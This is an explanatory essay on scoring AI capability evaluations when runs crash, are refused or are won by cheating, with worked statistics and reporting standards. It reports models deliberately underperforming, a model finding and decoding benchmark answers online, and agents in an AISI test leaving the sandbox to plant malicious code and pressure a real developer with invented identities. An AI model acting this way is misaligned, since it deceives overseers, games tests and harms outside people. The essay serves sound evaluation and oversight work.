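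A developer can argue that its model lacks a capability or that safeguards prevent people from using that capability. Refusals are evidence only for the second argument, and a thief could remove the safeguards from a stolen model. If an evaluator counts refusals as failures in a capability test, the result may appear to rule out the capability when it actually reflects the safeguards.

### Test awareness and suspected underperformance

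Models increasingly comment on being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about the evaluation environment. Such a comment alone doesn't justify excluding a run, because the instructions often describe the task as a test or a simulation. Those descriptions can be wrong. In four cybersecurity evaluations that Anthropic investigated, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the model to the real internet.

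A model's awareness that it is being tested can raise or lower its score. It may deliberately underperform so that it appears harmless. But MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found and decoded the answers online, which would raise its score.

Comparing runs in which the model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't can mislead. Suppose a model makes 50 runs of an easy task, which it passes half the time, and 50 runs of a hard one, which it passes a fifth of the time. It mentions being tested in 5 of the easy runs and 35 of the hard ones, perhaps because the hard task looks more artificial. On average, it will pass about 24% of the runs with a comment and 42.5% of the others, even if it is equally likely to pass a given task with or without a comment. A better experiment would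 use two versions of the same task, one with obvious signs of a test and one without, and assign them to runs at random.

Sometimes a transcript suggests that the model failed deliberately. A deliberate failure isn't evidence that the model lacks the ability, so it would be wrong to count it as an ordinary failure when ruling out a dangerous capability. Reviewers first have to confirm that the failure was deliberate, because these flags are often false alarms, including all seven for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

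If reviewers confirm that a model failed a run on purpose, discarding that run isn't enough. Suppose a model passes one of six runs and fails the other five, and in two of the failures it wrote that it would hold back. Discarding those two gives a score of 1 in 4. But a model that failed on purpose twice may have done so in the other three failures without writing it down, so its real success rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 6 to nearly 100%. The success still counts, because a model can't solve a task beyond its ability without cheating. But the failures no longer support a claim that the model lacks the capability, and the evaluator has to call the result inconclusive until they find a prompt or a form of training that makes the model try.

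### Runs stopped after an agent left the test

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. AISI was testing seven models in 122 runs on two simulated computer networks. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people and organisations outside the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, and its investigation has found no resulting harm.

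AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), which announced these events, doesn't say how AISI scored the 10 runs or those it cut short. AISI lists follow-up posts from October on why Claude Mythos 5 attempted the attack and how AISI has made its tests more secure.

Evaluators in the same situation will have two kinds of stopped run. In the first kind, the agent was working normally when the order to stop came. The missing results are much like those lost to a power cut, although longer runs are more likely to be interrupted. Evaluators can repeat these runs once the environment is safe.

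The runs in which an agent left the test are harder to handle, because they were stopped for what the model did. Discarding them would also affect the models unequally. AISI counted 19 actions outside the test. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them, both in one run, and Mythos 5 took the rest. Discarding all 10 runs would remove 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) but 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). These 10 runs were probably some of the most persistent attempts, which matter a great deal in a hacking test.

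Counting them simply as failures would hide that persistence. But the most serious attempts didn't work, so they don't prove that the model could carry out such an attack. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being alert. Under the sample protocol's rule for unforeseen cases, these runs would count as successes in the cautious score. If AISI stopped the run early, the main score has no recorded outcome to use, so the protocol needs another rule. One option is to have reviewers judge the work up to that point without knowing which model did it, and to report separately what the agent did outside the test.

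An agent's capability score shouldn't depend on what it believed about its situation. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent thought the software platform was probably real but seems to have concluded that the developers on it were part of the test. Those beliefs affect how worried people should be about the model's intentions, but the attempt took the same skill either way.

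The incident also exposed two problems that could affect runs in which the agent did not misbehave. First, a mistake in the prompt led the agent in some runs to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The sample protocol's rule for broken tasks applies to these runs. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since some agents went outside the test even with the correct instructions. Second, one agent left accounts and instructions in public for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them, so their runs were not independent. An evaluator who ignored this would report a confidence interval that was too narrow, and a pass might depend on help from an earlier run. The only safe course is to remove whatever the agents left behind and repeat every run in which an agent could have found it.

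AISI is introducing monitoring that can flag or block such actions as they happen. This should make incidents less serious, but it will also interrupt more runs, mostly those of the models that try hardest to exceed their limits. Evaluators who use such monitoring need to decide before the test starts how to handle blocked runs. If they discard them, the boldest models' scores will come only from their more cautious attempts.

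## Calculating a result when runs are missing or disputed

Some runs will still have no agreed outcome when an evaluator has to report a result. The developer may have withdrawn the model before anyone could repeat them, or the reviewers may disagree about how to interpret them. The evaluator has to calculate a score without knowing how those runs should count, and find out how much the score depends on how they are counted.

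In a hypothetical hacking test, a model attempts each of 10 tasks 6 times. The developer's policy is to strengthen safeguards if the model succeeds in at least 40% of runs. Twelve of the 60 runs are disputed because 5 crashed, 4 passed by cheating and 3 ended in refusals.

| Task | Clean successes | Clean failures | Disputed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | none |
| B | 5 | 1 | none |
| C | 4 | 1 | 1 crash |
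| D | 2 | 3 | 1 crash |
| E | 1 | 4 | 1 refusal |
| F | 0 | 2 | 4 cheating |
| G | 0 | 3 | 3 crashes |
| H | 0 | 4 | 2 refusals |
| I | 0 | 6 | none |
| J | 0 | 6 | none |
| Total | 18 | 30 | 12 |

Here are four ways to calculate the score:

| Treatment of the disputed runs | Successes | Score | Below 40%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all as failures | 18 of 60 | 30% | Yes |
| Discard all | 18 of 48 | 37.5% | Yes |
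| Count cheating as success and discard the rest | 22 of 52 | 42.3% | No |
| Count all as successes | 30 of 60 | 50% | No |

Whether the model needs stronger safeguards depends on which rule the evaluator uses. If they decided before the test to discard every disputed run, they can report 37.5% as the planned result, and nobody can accuse them of picking the rule for its score. But the rule could still be wrong, so 37.5% alone doesn't justify a claim that the model is below the threshold. The evaluator can say that the model passed between 30% and 50% of the runs, depending on how the disputed ones count, and that the test doesn't show whether it reached the 40% threshold. If the threshold were 25%, they could say the model reached it in this test, because the clean successes alone are enough.

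### Worst-case bounds

The 30% and 50% scores are worst-case bounds, a method associated with the economist Charles Manski. With *s* clean successes and *d* disputed runs out of *n*, they are

lower bound = s / n

upper bound = (s + d) / n

The gap between the bounds is d/n, here 12 of 60, or 20 percentage points. The bounds require no assumption about how often the disputed runs would have passed. Discarding those runs amounts to assuming that they would have passed as often as the clean ones, so the resulting score always falls within the bounds.

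It also helps to work out how many disputed runs would have to be successes to change the conclusion, which medical statisticians call a tipping-point analysis. Here the conclusion would change at 24 successes, or 40%, which would require 6 of the 12 disputed runs to be successes. If the disputed runs had the same success rate as the clean ones, 4 or 5 would be successes. A reader who thinks the model would have passed most of the crashed runs therefore has reason to doubt the conclusion.

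The bounds cover only the doubts the evaluator has listed. If some of the 18 clean successes involved cheating that nobody noticed, the true score could be below 30%. The evaluator also has to start from every run they launched. If the software has already replaced a crashed run with a successful repeat, the crashed run isn't among the 12 and the bounds are too narrow.

### Trying every defensible rule

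In a sensitivity analysis, an evaluator recalculates the result under each defensible rule to see whether the conclusion changes. The four scores above are a small example. A fuller analysis treats crashes, cheating and refusals separately. The evaluator can count each kind as failure, count it as success or exclude it, which makes 27 combinations.

| Crashes | Cheating | Refusals fail | Refusals discarded | Refusals succeed |
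|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Fail | 30.0% | 31.6% | 35.0% |
| Fail | Discarded | 32.1% | 34.0% | 37.5% |
| Fail | Succeed | 36.7% | 38.6% | 41.7% |
| Discarded | Fail | 32.7% | 34.6% | 38.2% |
| Discarded | Discarded | 35.3% | 37.5% | 41.2% |
| Discarded | Succeed | 40.0% | 42.3% | 45.5% |
| Succeed | Fail | 38.3% | 40.4% | 43.3% |
| Succeed | Discarded | 41.1% | 43.4% | 46.4% |
| Succeed | Succeed | 45.0% | 47.4% | 50.0% |

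Psychologists call this a multiverse analysis. Steegen, Tuerlinckx, Gelman and Vanpaemel introduced the name in 2016, when they reanalysed a study of women's menstrual cycles and their religious and political attitudes. They prepared the raw data in every way they thought reasonable and reported all the results. Vaccaro's 2,430 combinations in the anchoring test apply the same idea to language models.

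Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who also wrote *False-Positive Psychology*, developed a similar method called specification curve analysis. They sort the results from lowest to highest, plot them as a curve, and mark under each point which choices produced it. In the hacking test, 8 of the 13 results at 40% or above count crashes as successes. Crashes affect the result most because there are more of them, so they are worth looking at first.

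The share of rules that favour a conclusion isn't the probability that the conclusion is true. It depends on which rules someone put on the list, so it can change even when the model's results stay the same. Under the full list, 14 of the 27 calculated results are below the 40% threshold. But refusals are poor evidence that a model lacks a capability, so an evaluator making a rule-out claim has good reason to drop the column that counts them as failures. That leaves 8 results below the threshold and 10 above it. If the evaluator finds from the logs that the machine caused the crashes, counting those as failures is hard to defend too, and dropping those results leaves 3 below and 9 above.

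The table pools all the runs, while the sample protocol averages the tasks' pass rates, a difference that is easy to overlook. The two methods agree if every run counts, but they can differ once the evaluator discards some. With all 12 disputed runs discarded, the average over tasks is 32.3%, compared with 37.5% when runs are pooled, because most of the discarded runs came from tasks that the model otherwise failed. Counting cheating as success and discarding the other disputed runs now gives 39.0%, which is below the 40% threshold. Only 7 of the 27 results reach the threshold when averaged over tasks.

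### Runs of the same task are alike

So far, the calculations describe only these 60 runs. Another 60 would come out differently by chance, and evaluators usually show this with a confidence interval. The ordinary 95% interval for a score *p* from *n* runs is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

This gives 18% to 42% when all disputed runs are counted as failures. But the formula assumes that each run is independent, and runs of the same task tend to end the same way. METR gives an example from GPT-5, whose 50% time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. A sixth attempt at a task the model has failed five times adds little information.

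A simple remedy is to treat each task, rather than each run, as one observation. The evaluator calculates the ten pass rates, finds their standard deviation, divides it by the square root of 10 and multiplies by 2.26, the value for 95% confidence with ten observations. In the hacking test the standard deviation is 39 percentage points, so the interval is 30% plus or minus 28 percentage points, or 2% to 58%. The 60 runs provide about as much information as 14 independent runs.

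This interval is calculated as if the ten tasks were a sample from a larger set of possible hacking tasks. For a claim about only these ten tasks, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty, and the interval shrinks to about 23% to 37%. The narrower interval is rarely useful, because few people care about only these ten tasks.

METR computes its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which allows for both kinds of variation. It randomly draws families of related tasks from the real data, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and it can draw the same item more than once. It refits the curve to each dataset drawn this way, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the results. These intervals can be very wide. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20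 hours 25 minutes, and stressed that the measure is not precise.

### Why a confidence interval leaves out the choice of rule

A confidence interval shows how much a score would vary if the evaluator repeated the test and scored it the same way. Bootstrapping resamples the scores but keeps each scoring decision fixed. If a reviewer has marked a cheating run as a failure, it counts as a failure in every resample that includes it.

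If the hacking test had 100 tasks with the same mix of outcomes, counting all disputed runs as failures would give an interval of about 23% to 37%, and counting them all as successes would give about 44% to 56%. An evaluator who made the first choice would report that the model was below the threshold, and one who made the second would report that it was above, each apparently with 95% confidence.

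To account for the choice of rule, evaluators can calculate an interval under each defensible rule and report the lowest and highest limits. In the ten-task test, the interval is 2% to 58% if all disputed runs count as failures and 26% to 74% if they all count as successes, so the combined range is 2% to 74%. This range is cautious, and its confidence level is no longer exactly 95%. Both intervals are wide, so ten tasks can't settle the question even if everyone agrees on how to count the disputed runs.

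### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from the first runs to the conclusion

In METR's November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, several rules gave different scores but led to the same conclusion. METR had two weeks for the evaluation, and it made one of its largest exclusions before any of the disputes about scoring. On 12 November, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. The report's results come from after that notice, except where it refers to an early version of the model.

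Counting the 14 runs with confirmed cheating (4% of the runs) as failures lowered the upper end of the time horizon's 95% interval from 10 hours to 6. Such a large change from rescoring so few runs indicates that the original interval did not include uncertainty about how to score cheating.

METR's four estimates of the time horizon ranged from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 5 hours 15 minutes, depending on whether it accepted the cheating and whether it dropped the seven faulty tasks. Dropping the tasks alone raised the horizon by 28%, and accepting the cheating alone raised it by 42%. Multiplying the two effects would give about 4 hours 55 minutes, 20 minutes less than METR found with both changes, so it is worth calculating combinations directly. The intervals differ even more. The main one runs from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes and contains all four estimates. With both changes,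 the interval runs from 2 hours to 17.4 hours, and its upper end is three times as high.

METR looked for faulty tasks only in failed runs and called this search highly biased, so the 3 hours 28 minutes it got after excluding the faulty tasks it found is not a corrected version of the main estimate. METR also expected that a longer search would find more faults and raise the estimate further, so 5 hours 15 minutes is not an upper bound.

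The conclusion held under all four estimates because each was a long way below the level that worried METR. METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's further development over the next six months could produce AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, or that can survive and spread without human help. It made its forecast in three steps:

1. It used a bootstrap to produce many plausible pairs of a current time horizon and a rate of growth.
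2. It moved the current horizon 60 days into the past, in case OpenAI had been using an equally capable model internally before the release, and projected it forward at the estimated rate.
3. For each future date it took a value higher than 97.5% of the projections, which came to 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

METR thought that most reasonable versions of this calculation would give a horizon below 20 hours, and that even a model with a 20-hour horizon would be too unreliable. Such a model would fail half the tasks that take an expert 20 hours, and agents tend to do worse in messy real work than on benchmarks.

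The forecast is closer than the current estimates to the 20 hours that METR had argued were safe. METR seems to have based it on the main estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes. If accepting the cheating and dropping the seven tasks raised the forecast in the same proportion as the current horizon, it would be about 26 hours, which is above that level. METR's conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is therefore better supported than its conclusion about the following six months, for which it published no comparable set of estimates. With GPT-5.6 Sol, even the current estimates depended too heavily on the treatment of cheating for METR to rely on them.

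### Choices in the statistical model

Evaluators can also disagree about the curve used to convert runs into a time horizon. In March 2026, METR published a note on how much such choices matter, after the discovery of a mistake in its own calculation. A penalty term had made all the fitted curves too shallow.

| What METR changed | Effect on recent models' 50% time horizons |
|---|---|
| Removed the penalty term | Up to 20% lower |
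| Used other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower |
| Left out tasks that are publicly available | Usually within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Capped the length of every task at 8 hours | 10–15% lower |
| Allowed for errors in the estimated task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0% to 60% is possible |

Scoring disputed runs as successes can lower a model's estimated time horizon, so it does not always give a worst-case bound. When METR changed every Claude Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, the model's 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very easy task, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower. Changing them to successes makes the curve steeper, and it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

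So an evaluator who counts a crashed run of a short task as a failure may lengthen the model's time horizon, and counting every disputed run as a success may not give the highest estimate. Counting all the missing or disputed runs as failures, then all as successes, gives the bounds on a plain success rate, but to bound a time horizon the evaluator has to try the combinations of successes and failures. METR saw a large effect only for Opus 4.6, then the model closest to the limit of METR's tasks, but rule-out claims are usually about models near that limit.

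METR concluded that reasonable choices generally stay within its very wide intervals, and that the selection of tasks matters more than the analysis. This is fair for most of the changes taken one at a time, but the note also combines some of them for Opus 4.6. Allowing for errors in task length and including only private tasks gave horizons between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes across four different curves, less than half the published 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% interval for the 12-hour estimate as 5.3 to 66 hours, so the combined changes take the estimate to the bottom of the interval. Cotra, who works at METR, writes that it is very hard to distinguish levels of capability in this range.

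Evaluators can test one curve against another. METR left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each type of curve to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the results on the missing family. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model predicted them best. Fithian ran a similar test, in which more flexible curves predicted results better than METR's. No such test can show whether a cheating run should count as a success, because that depends on what the evaluator wants to measure.

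These choices tend to affect claims about trends less than claims about thresholds. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% under every variation. But if METR's human completion times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount doesn't change the growth rate, but it can easily move a model across a fixed threshold.

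METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes a section of robustness checks and appendices on time horizon diagnostics and on how METR estimates task difficulty. Its title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

### Are wide bounds any use?

A range of 30% to 50% doesn't settle whether a developer should release a model when the threshold is 40%. Critics also object that worst-case bounds include absurd possibilities. They argue that the case where all 12 disputed runs are successes shouldn't influence a decision, because nobody expects it.

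The second objection is partly right. An evaluator who has evidence about the disputed runs can use it to narrow the bounds. For example, if all three crashes on task G came after the model had deleted a file it needed to solve the task, the evaluator could count those runs as failures and explain why, which would lower the upper bound from 50% to 45%. But a single precise score also depends on assumptions about the disputed runs, and readers usually can't see what those assumptions are.

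The better reply to both objections is that the bounds show which runs to repeat. Suppose the evaluator fixes the fault behind the 5 crashes and resumes those runs from just before they crashed. One passes and four fail, which leaves 19 clean successes and 7 disputed runs, so the bounds are 31.7% and 43.3%. All the cheating happened on task F, so the evaluator closes the loophole and repeats all six runs of that task, including the two that had failed without cheating. One of the six passes, and the bounds narrow to 33.3% and 38.3%.

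The three remaining refusals no longer matter, because the score would be below 40% even if all three counted as successes. The evaluator has resolved the dispute with 11 runs, without repeating the other 49 or deciding how to count refusals. Those 11 runs are still expensive if they take 12 hours each and use millions of tokens, but the evaluator knows in advance what they can settle.

The policy determines what happens if nobody pays for the repeats. If a developer may release a model after an inconclusive test, it gains from wide bounds and has little reason to fix crashes. If stronger safeguards apply until the test shows that the model is below the threshold, the developer has a strong reason to help resolve the disputed runs. It is best to settle the policy before the test, along with the exclusion rules.

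Resolving disputed runs doesn't remove the uncertainty from having so few tasks. Even with the three refusals counted as failures, the final score of 33.3% is less than 7 percentage points below the 40% threshold. If pass rates vary between tasks as much as they did here, the evaluator would need roughly 130 tasks to get a 95% interval entirely below the threshold.

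## Reporting what was left out and checking a report

Readers can recalculate a score under a different exclusion rule only if they know how many runs of each kind there were. Most reports don't give these numbers by default, since none of the 50 software projects that Masters and colleagues examined shows the number of failed runs next to the score.

Medical researchers have a standard way of accounting for missing patients. Since 1996, many journals have asked for trial reports that follow CONSORT, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials. Its best-known part is a flow diagram that starts with everyone the researchers considered for the trial. It then shows how many they excluded and why, how many they assigned to each treatment, how many dropped out, and how many were in the final analysis. The numbers have to add up from one box to the next, so readers can see whether any patients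 are unaccounted for.

### A minimum report

For each model and each group of tasks, evaluators can report how many runs they planned, launched, repeated, discarded, rescored and scored, and how many crashed.

The table below does this for the 60-run hacking test in the previous section, after the evaluator resumed the five crashed runs and repeated task F. Suppose that the evaluator sorted the tasks into short (A–E) and long (F–J) before the test, and that the resumed run that passed was on task C. The three refusals remain unresolved, and the planned rule is to discard them.

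| Runs | Short tasks | Long tasks | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Launched, including repeats | 30 | 36 | 66 |
| Crashed, then resumed | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Replaced by a repeat | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Discarded after a refusal | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rescored | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scored | 29 | 28 | 57 |
| Passed | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Reported pass rate | 65.5% | 3.6% | 35.1% |

The numbers add up, since 66 launches minus 6 replaced runs and 3 discarded ones leaves 57 scored runs. Splitting them by task group also shows that 9 of the 12 disputed runs were on long tasks, which a single total would have hidden.

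A second table can record the reason for each decision, when the evaluator wrote the rule, who applied it, whether they knew the score, and the score afterwards. The details here are invented, but the scores follow from the example.

| Step | Reason | Rule written | Who decided | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (as first recorded) | | | | 22 of 60 (36.7%) |
| Resume 5 crashed runs | A full disk | Before the test | An engineer who saw only error logs | 23 of 60 (38.3%) |
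| Repeat task F | The model could read the answer file | After the test | Two reviewers who knew the score | 20 of 60 (33.3%) |
| Discard 3 refusals | The backup prompt also failed | Before the test | Nobody, because the rule left no choice | 20 of 57 (35.1%) |

Repeating task F deserves the most scrutiny because it moved the score more than any other step, and the people who did it knew the score and wrote the rule afterwards. They were probably right to repeat it, since a model that reads the answer file hasn't solved the task. But a reader who rejects that step and counts the refusals as successes gets 26 of 60, or 43.3%, which is above the 40% threshold. Someone who saw only "35.1%" wouldn't know that the conclusion depended on task F.

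Some reports now need a row for runs that a monitor stopped. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier the company built to detect when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to end any run that goes outside the agreed scope. The runs that such monitors stop may be among the most informative, as the AISI incident showed.

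It also helps to report how many warnings reviewers dismissed. Anthropic found that people had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use too long. The same mistake in an evaluation would leave a broken task in the score. If a report lists only confirmed faults, readers can't tell that reviewers dismissed other warnings.

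### What STREAM asks for

STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria, and a report earns one point for each it fully meets and half a point for each it partly meets. Only information in the report counts. The total measures how much a developer disclosed, so a report on a badly designed test can score well if it describes the test fully.

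Several criteria apply to exclusions. Developers have to give the number of questions the model attempted and, if they used only part of a test, how they chose that part. They have to explain how they handled ambiguous questions, for example by excluding them. If refusals affected the results, they should disclose how much, for example by giving the number of questions the model refused. They also have to state whether they decided before or after the test which score ranges would rule a capability in or out.

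The most relevant STREAM criterion is to report the number of runs "included for the statistics reported". An evaluator who launches 14 runs, drops 4 and averages the other 10 meets it by writing "10". None of the 28 criteria covers how many runs the evaluator launched or discarded. If human experts take the same test for comparison, developers have to mention any problems during the test, such as participants who ignored the instructions, but STREAM has no matching requirement for the model's runs.

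McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to show good reporting. In one, three graders discuss each answer they disagree on for 15 minutes and exclude those they can't settle, which come to 7% of responses. In another, the model's mean score is 47.3%. If both came from the same test, the score over all responses could be anywhere from 44.0% to 51.0%. The first sample answer gives the share of exclusions, which is more than most reports do, but readers also need the score with the disputed answers all counted as wrong and all counted as right.

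STREAM recommends reporting the maximum score as well as the mean, because even one dangerous answer can matter. In the sample answer, the best run scored 68.8%, and the standard deviation was 8.2 percentage points. That run is 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, so an evaluator who followed the common psychology rule of removing results more than two standard deviations from the mean would discard it. If there were ten runs, discarding it would lower the mean only to 44.9% but would remove the strongest evidence of danger.

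Another criterion is whether developers state what evidence would have falsified their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered this in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. In the sample answer, a developer sends the British and American government institutes five conditions before testing, and the model gets a higher risk rating if at least three of them hold. One condition is that the model raises novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points, and another is that testers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time.

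This criterion makes it harder to move the threshold after seeing the result, but an evaluator can still change the score by changing which runs count. In the 60-run test, the claim that the model is below the threshold is falsified if at least 40% of runs succeed. Whether the original score met that condition depended on how the evaluator treated the disputed runs, so a falsification condition is incomplete without the exclusion rules.

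### Rollout cards and Evaluation Cards

Masters and colleagues propose a format that covers exclusions much more directly. A "rollout" is their word for a run, and a rollout card is a package of files that evaluators publish with a score. It has four parts:

- The record of each run, including the task, the environment, what the agent did, the files it produced, the timing and how the run ended. A failure appears as a status in this record, so an error can't keep a run out of the log.
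- A list of the rules that turned the runs into scores, with their versions.
- A "drops manifest" for each rule, which lists the data the analysis used and the filters or exclusions it applied.
- A note on what the evaluator released. It might be the full transcript, a redacted one, one that only approved people can read, or just a summary.

A reader with such a card can apply a different exclusion rule and recalculate the score. Masters and colleagues describe a case without one, in which the language model LLaMA-65B scored 63.7 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with one evaluation program and 48.8 with another. Neither program's developers published the prompts and answers, so an outsider can't rescore the answers.

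Records can also reveal things the original researchers weren't looking for. Masters and colleagues used files published by GAP, a tool-safety project, and found that 20.6% of the agent responses certified as safe were accompanied by forbidden tool calls.

The drops manifest covers what an analysis left out of the record, but if software deletes a crashed run before anyone saves it, the run won't appear in the record or the manifest. The manifest also doesn't show who chose the exclusions or whether they had seen the score. Masters and colleagues' software fills in much of the manifest automatically, but evaluators who write their own scoring rules have to declare some of the losses themselves.

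*Evaluation Cards* instead collects what developers and evaluators have already published and combines it into one record per result. Its framework includes run logging and changes made during a test, but the cards leave decisions such as a fix partway through to linked documents, for example a preregistration. The researchers didn't want to give evaluators another form to fill in, because few people had adopted earlier ones. This makes the cards much easier to produce, but they can't reveal an exclusion that nobody published.

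The cards show how little published information there is to compile. For the median benchmark, published documentation covers 10.7% of the items in the schema. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one organisation has reported a result. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different exclusion rules may explain some of these differences, but so may different prompts or settings.

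| Item in the minimum report | STREAM | *Evaluation Cards* | Rollout card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs launched | Only runs behind the reported statistics | Run logging, in general terms | Yes, if someone saved the run |
| Crashes | No | Run logging, in general terms | Yes, as a status |
| Refusals | Yes, if they affected the results | No separate heading | In the record of each run |
| Discarded runs | No, only discarded questions | Left to linked documents | Yes, in the drops manifest |
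| Date of the rule | For score thresholds | Left to linked documents | Version of the scoring rule |
| Who decided and what they knew | Whether human graders were blinded | Left to linked documents | Not in the drops manifest |
| Score before and after exclusion | No | No, but it flags results that differ between sources | Readers can calculate it |

Evaluators could combine STREAM and the rollout card without much trouble. STREAM's criterion on the number of runs would cover most of what is missing if it included how many runs were launched, how many were discarded, and the score before and after discarding them. The rollout card could supply the evidence for these figures.

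### Official guidance and Anthropic's recommendations

Developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. The report has to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. These samples allow officials to make checks that a table of scores doesn't, but only if the developer draws them from all the runs. If the developer discards anomalous runs first, none of them can appear in the samples. The public may see only a summary of the report.

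NIST's advice on scoring runs with cheating, described earlier, depends on how many such runs there are, so readers can't tell whether an evaluator followed it sensibly unless the report gives that number.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) gives advice on designing, running and reporting safety tests. It covers propensity, meaning how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm, rather than specific capabilities, so it isn't a substitute for STREAM. This difference affects which runs an evaluator should exclude. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 60, gives harmless answers to 30 and gives harmful answers to 10. In a propensity test, each refusal counts as a good result, and the rate of harmful answers is 10%. An evaluator who discards refusals, as a capability tester reasonably might, would report 25%. Evaluators who take both measurements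 from the same runs therefore need separate exclusion rules and separate counts.

### How to check a report

Suppose a report compares two models on 50 hacking tasks, with six runs of each task. It gives the older model a pass rate of 19.9% and the newer one 19.0%, and concludes that both are safely below a threshold of 25%.

The number of runs should equal tasks times seeds, here 300 per model. Even if the report gives no totals, the percentages may show that some runs are missing. With 300 runs marked pass or fail, every possible score is a multiple of a third of a percentage point, so it must end in .0, .3 or .7 when rounded to one decimal place, and 19.9% is impossible. Psychologists use a similar check, the GRIM test, to find errors in published averages. A possible score doesn't prove that every run was counted, since 19.0% could be 57 passes in 300 runs but could also come from fewer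 runs. Partial credit or unequal weights can also produce a score like 19.9% when no run is missing.

The reader asks the evaluator for the totals and learns that the older model's score comes from 58 passes in 291 runs and the newer model's from 48 in 252. The evaluator excluded 3% of the older model's runs and 16% of the newer model's. With these totals, the worst-case bounds from the previous section are 19.3% to 22.3% for the older model and 16% to 32% for the newer one. The older model is below the threshold in this test even if every excluded run counts as a pass, but the newer one may not be.

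Next, the reader asks for the scores before exclusion. The newer model originally had 70 passes in 300 runs, so the evaluator excluded 22 of the 70 passes (31%) and 26 of the 230 failures (11%), which lowered the score from 23.3% to 19.0%. There may be a good reason for this, such as the newer model having cheated in all 22 passes, so the reader can use the difference in exclusion rates only to decide which runs to examine.

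Someone has to read transcripts to find out whether the discarded passes were genuine successes. The most useful sample comes from those passes, and the reader or an independent person should choose it at random from the list of launches. If 5 of the 22 discarded passes were genuine, a random sample of 10 of them would include at least one genuine success 97% of the time. Five transcripts drawn at random from all 300 runs would include at least one of the 22 only 32% of the time, so a small general sample, like the five transcripts the EU code requires, is a poor way to check exclusions.

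A report that omits these numbers isn't evidence that anyone dropped runs, since the evaluator may have run everything once without a fault and seen no need to say so. Numbers that don't match may also have an innocent explanation. The abstract of *Evaluation Cards* gives 101,843 results and 10 interviews, while the introduction gives 101,955 results and 12 interviewees, probably because the paper mixes figures from two drafts or two versions of the database. It makes sense to ask the evaluator before assuming anything worse.

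### Four reports from the second half of 2026

These checks are harder to apply to real documents, which rarely fit the pattern of tasks times seeds. Four documents from the second half of 2026 show what evaluators and developers disclose.

AISI's August incident report, described earlier, gives the total number of runs and enough detail to compare how often each model acted outside the test. But readers can't tell from it how the incident affected any capability score.

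The second document shows why the total matters. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from runs where it thought Claude could have reached the internet. In a letter, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress asked which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether there had been any other incidents. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth. The first scan had missed a set of transcripts, which the company found while assembling material to share with METR.

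Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. A reader who knew only that the first scan covered 141,000 transcripts might have been reassured without knowing how many it should have covered.

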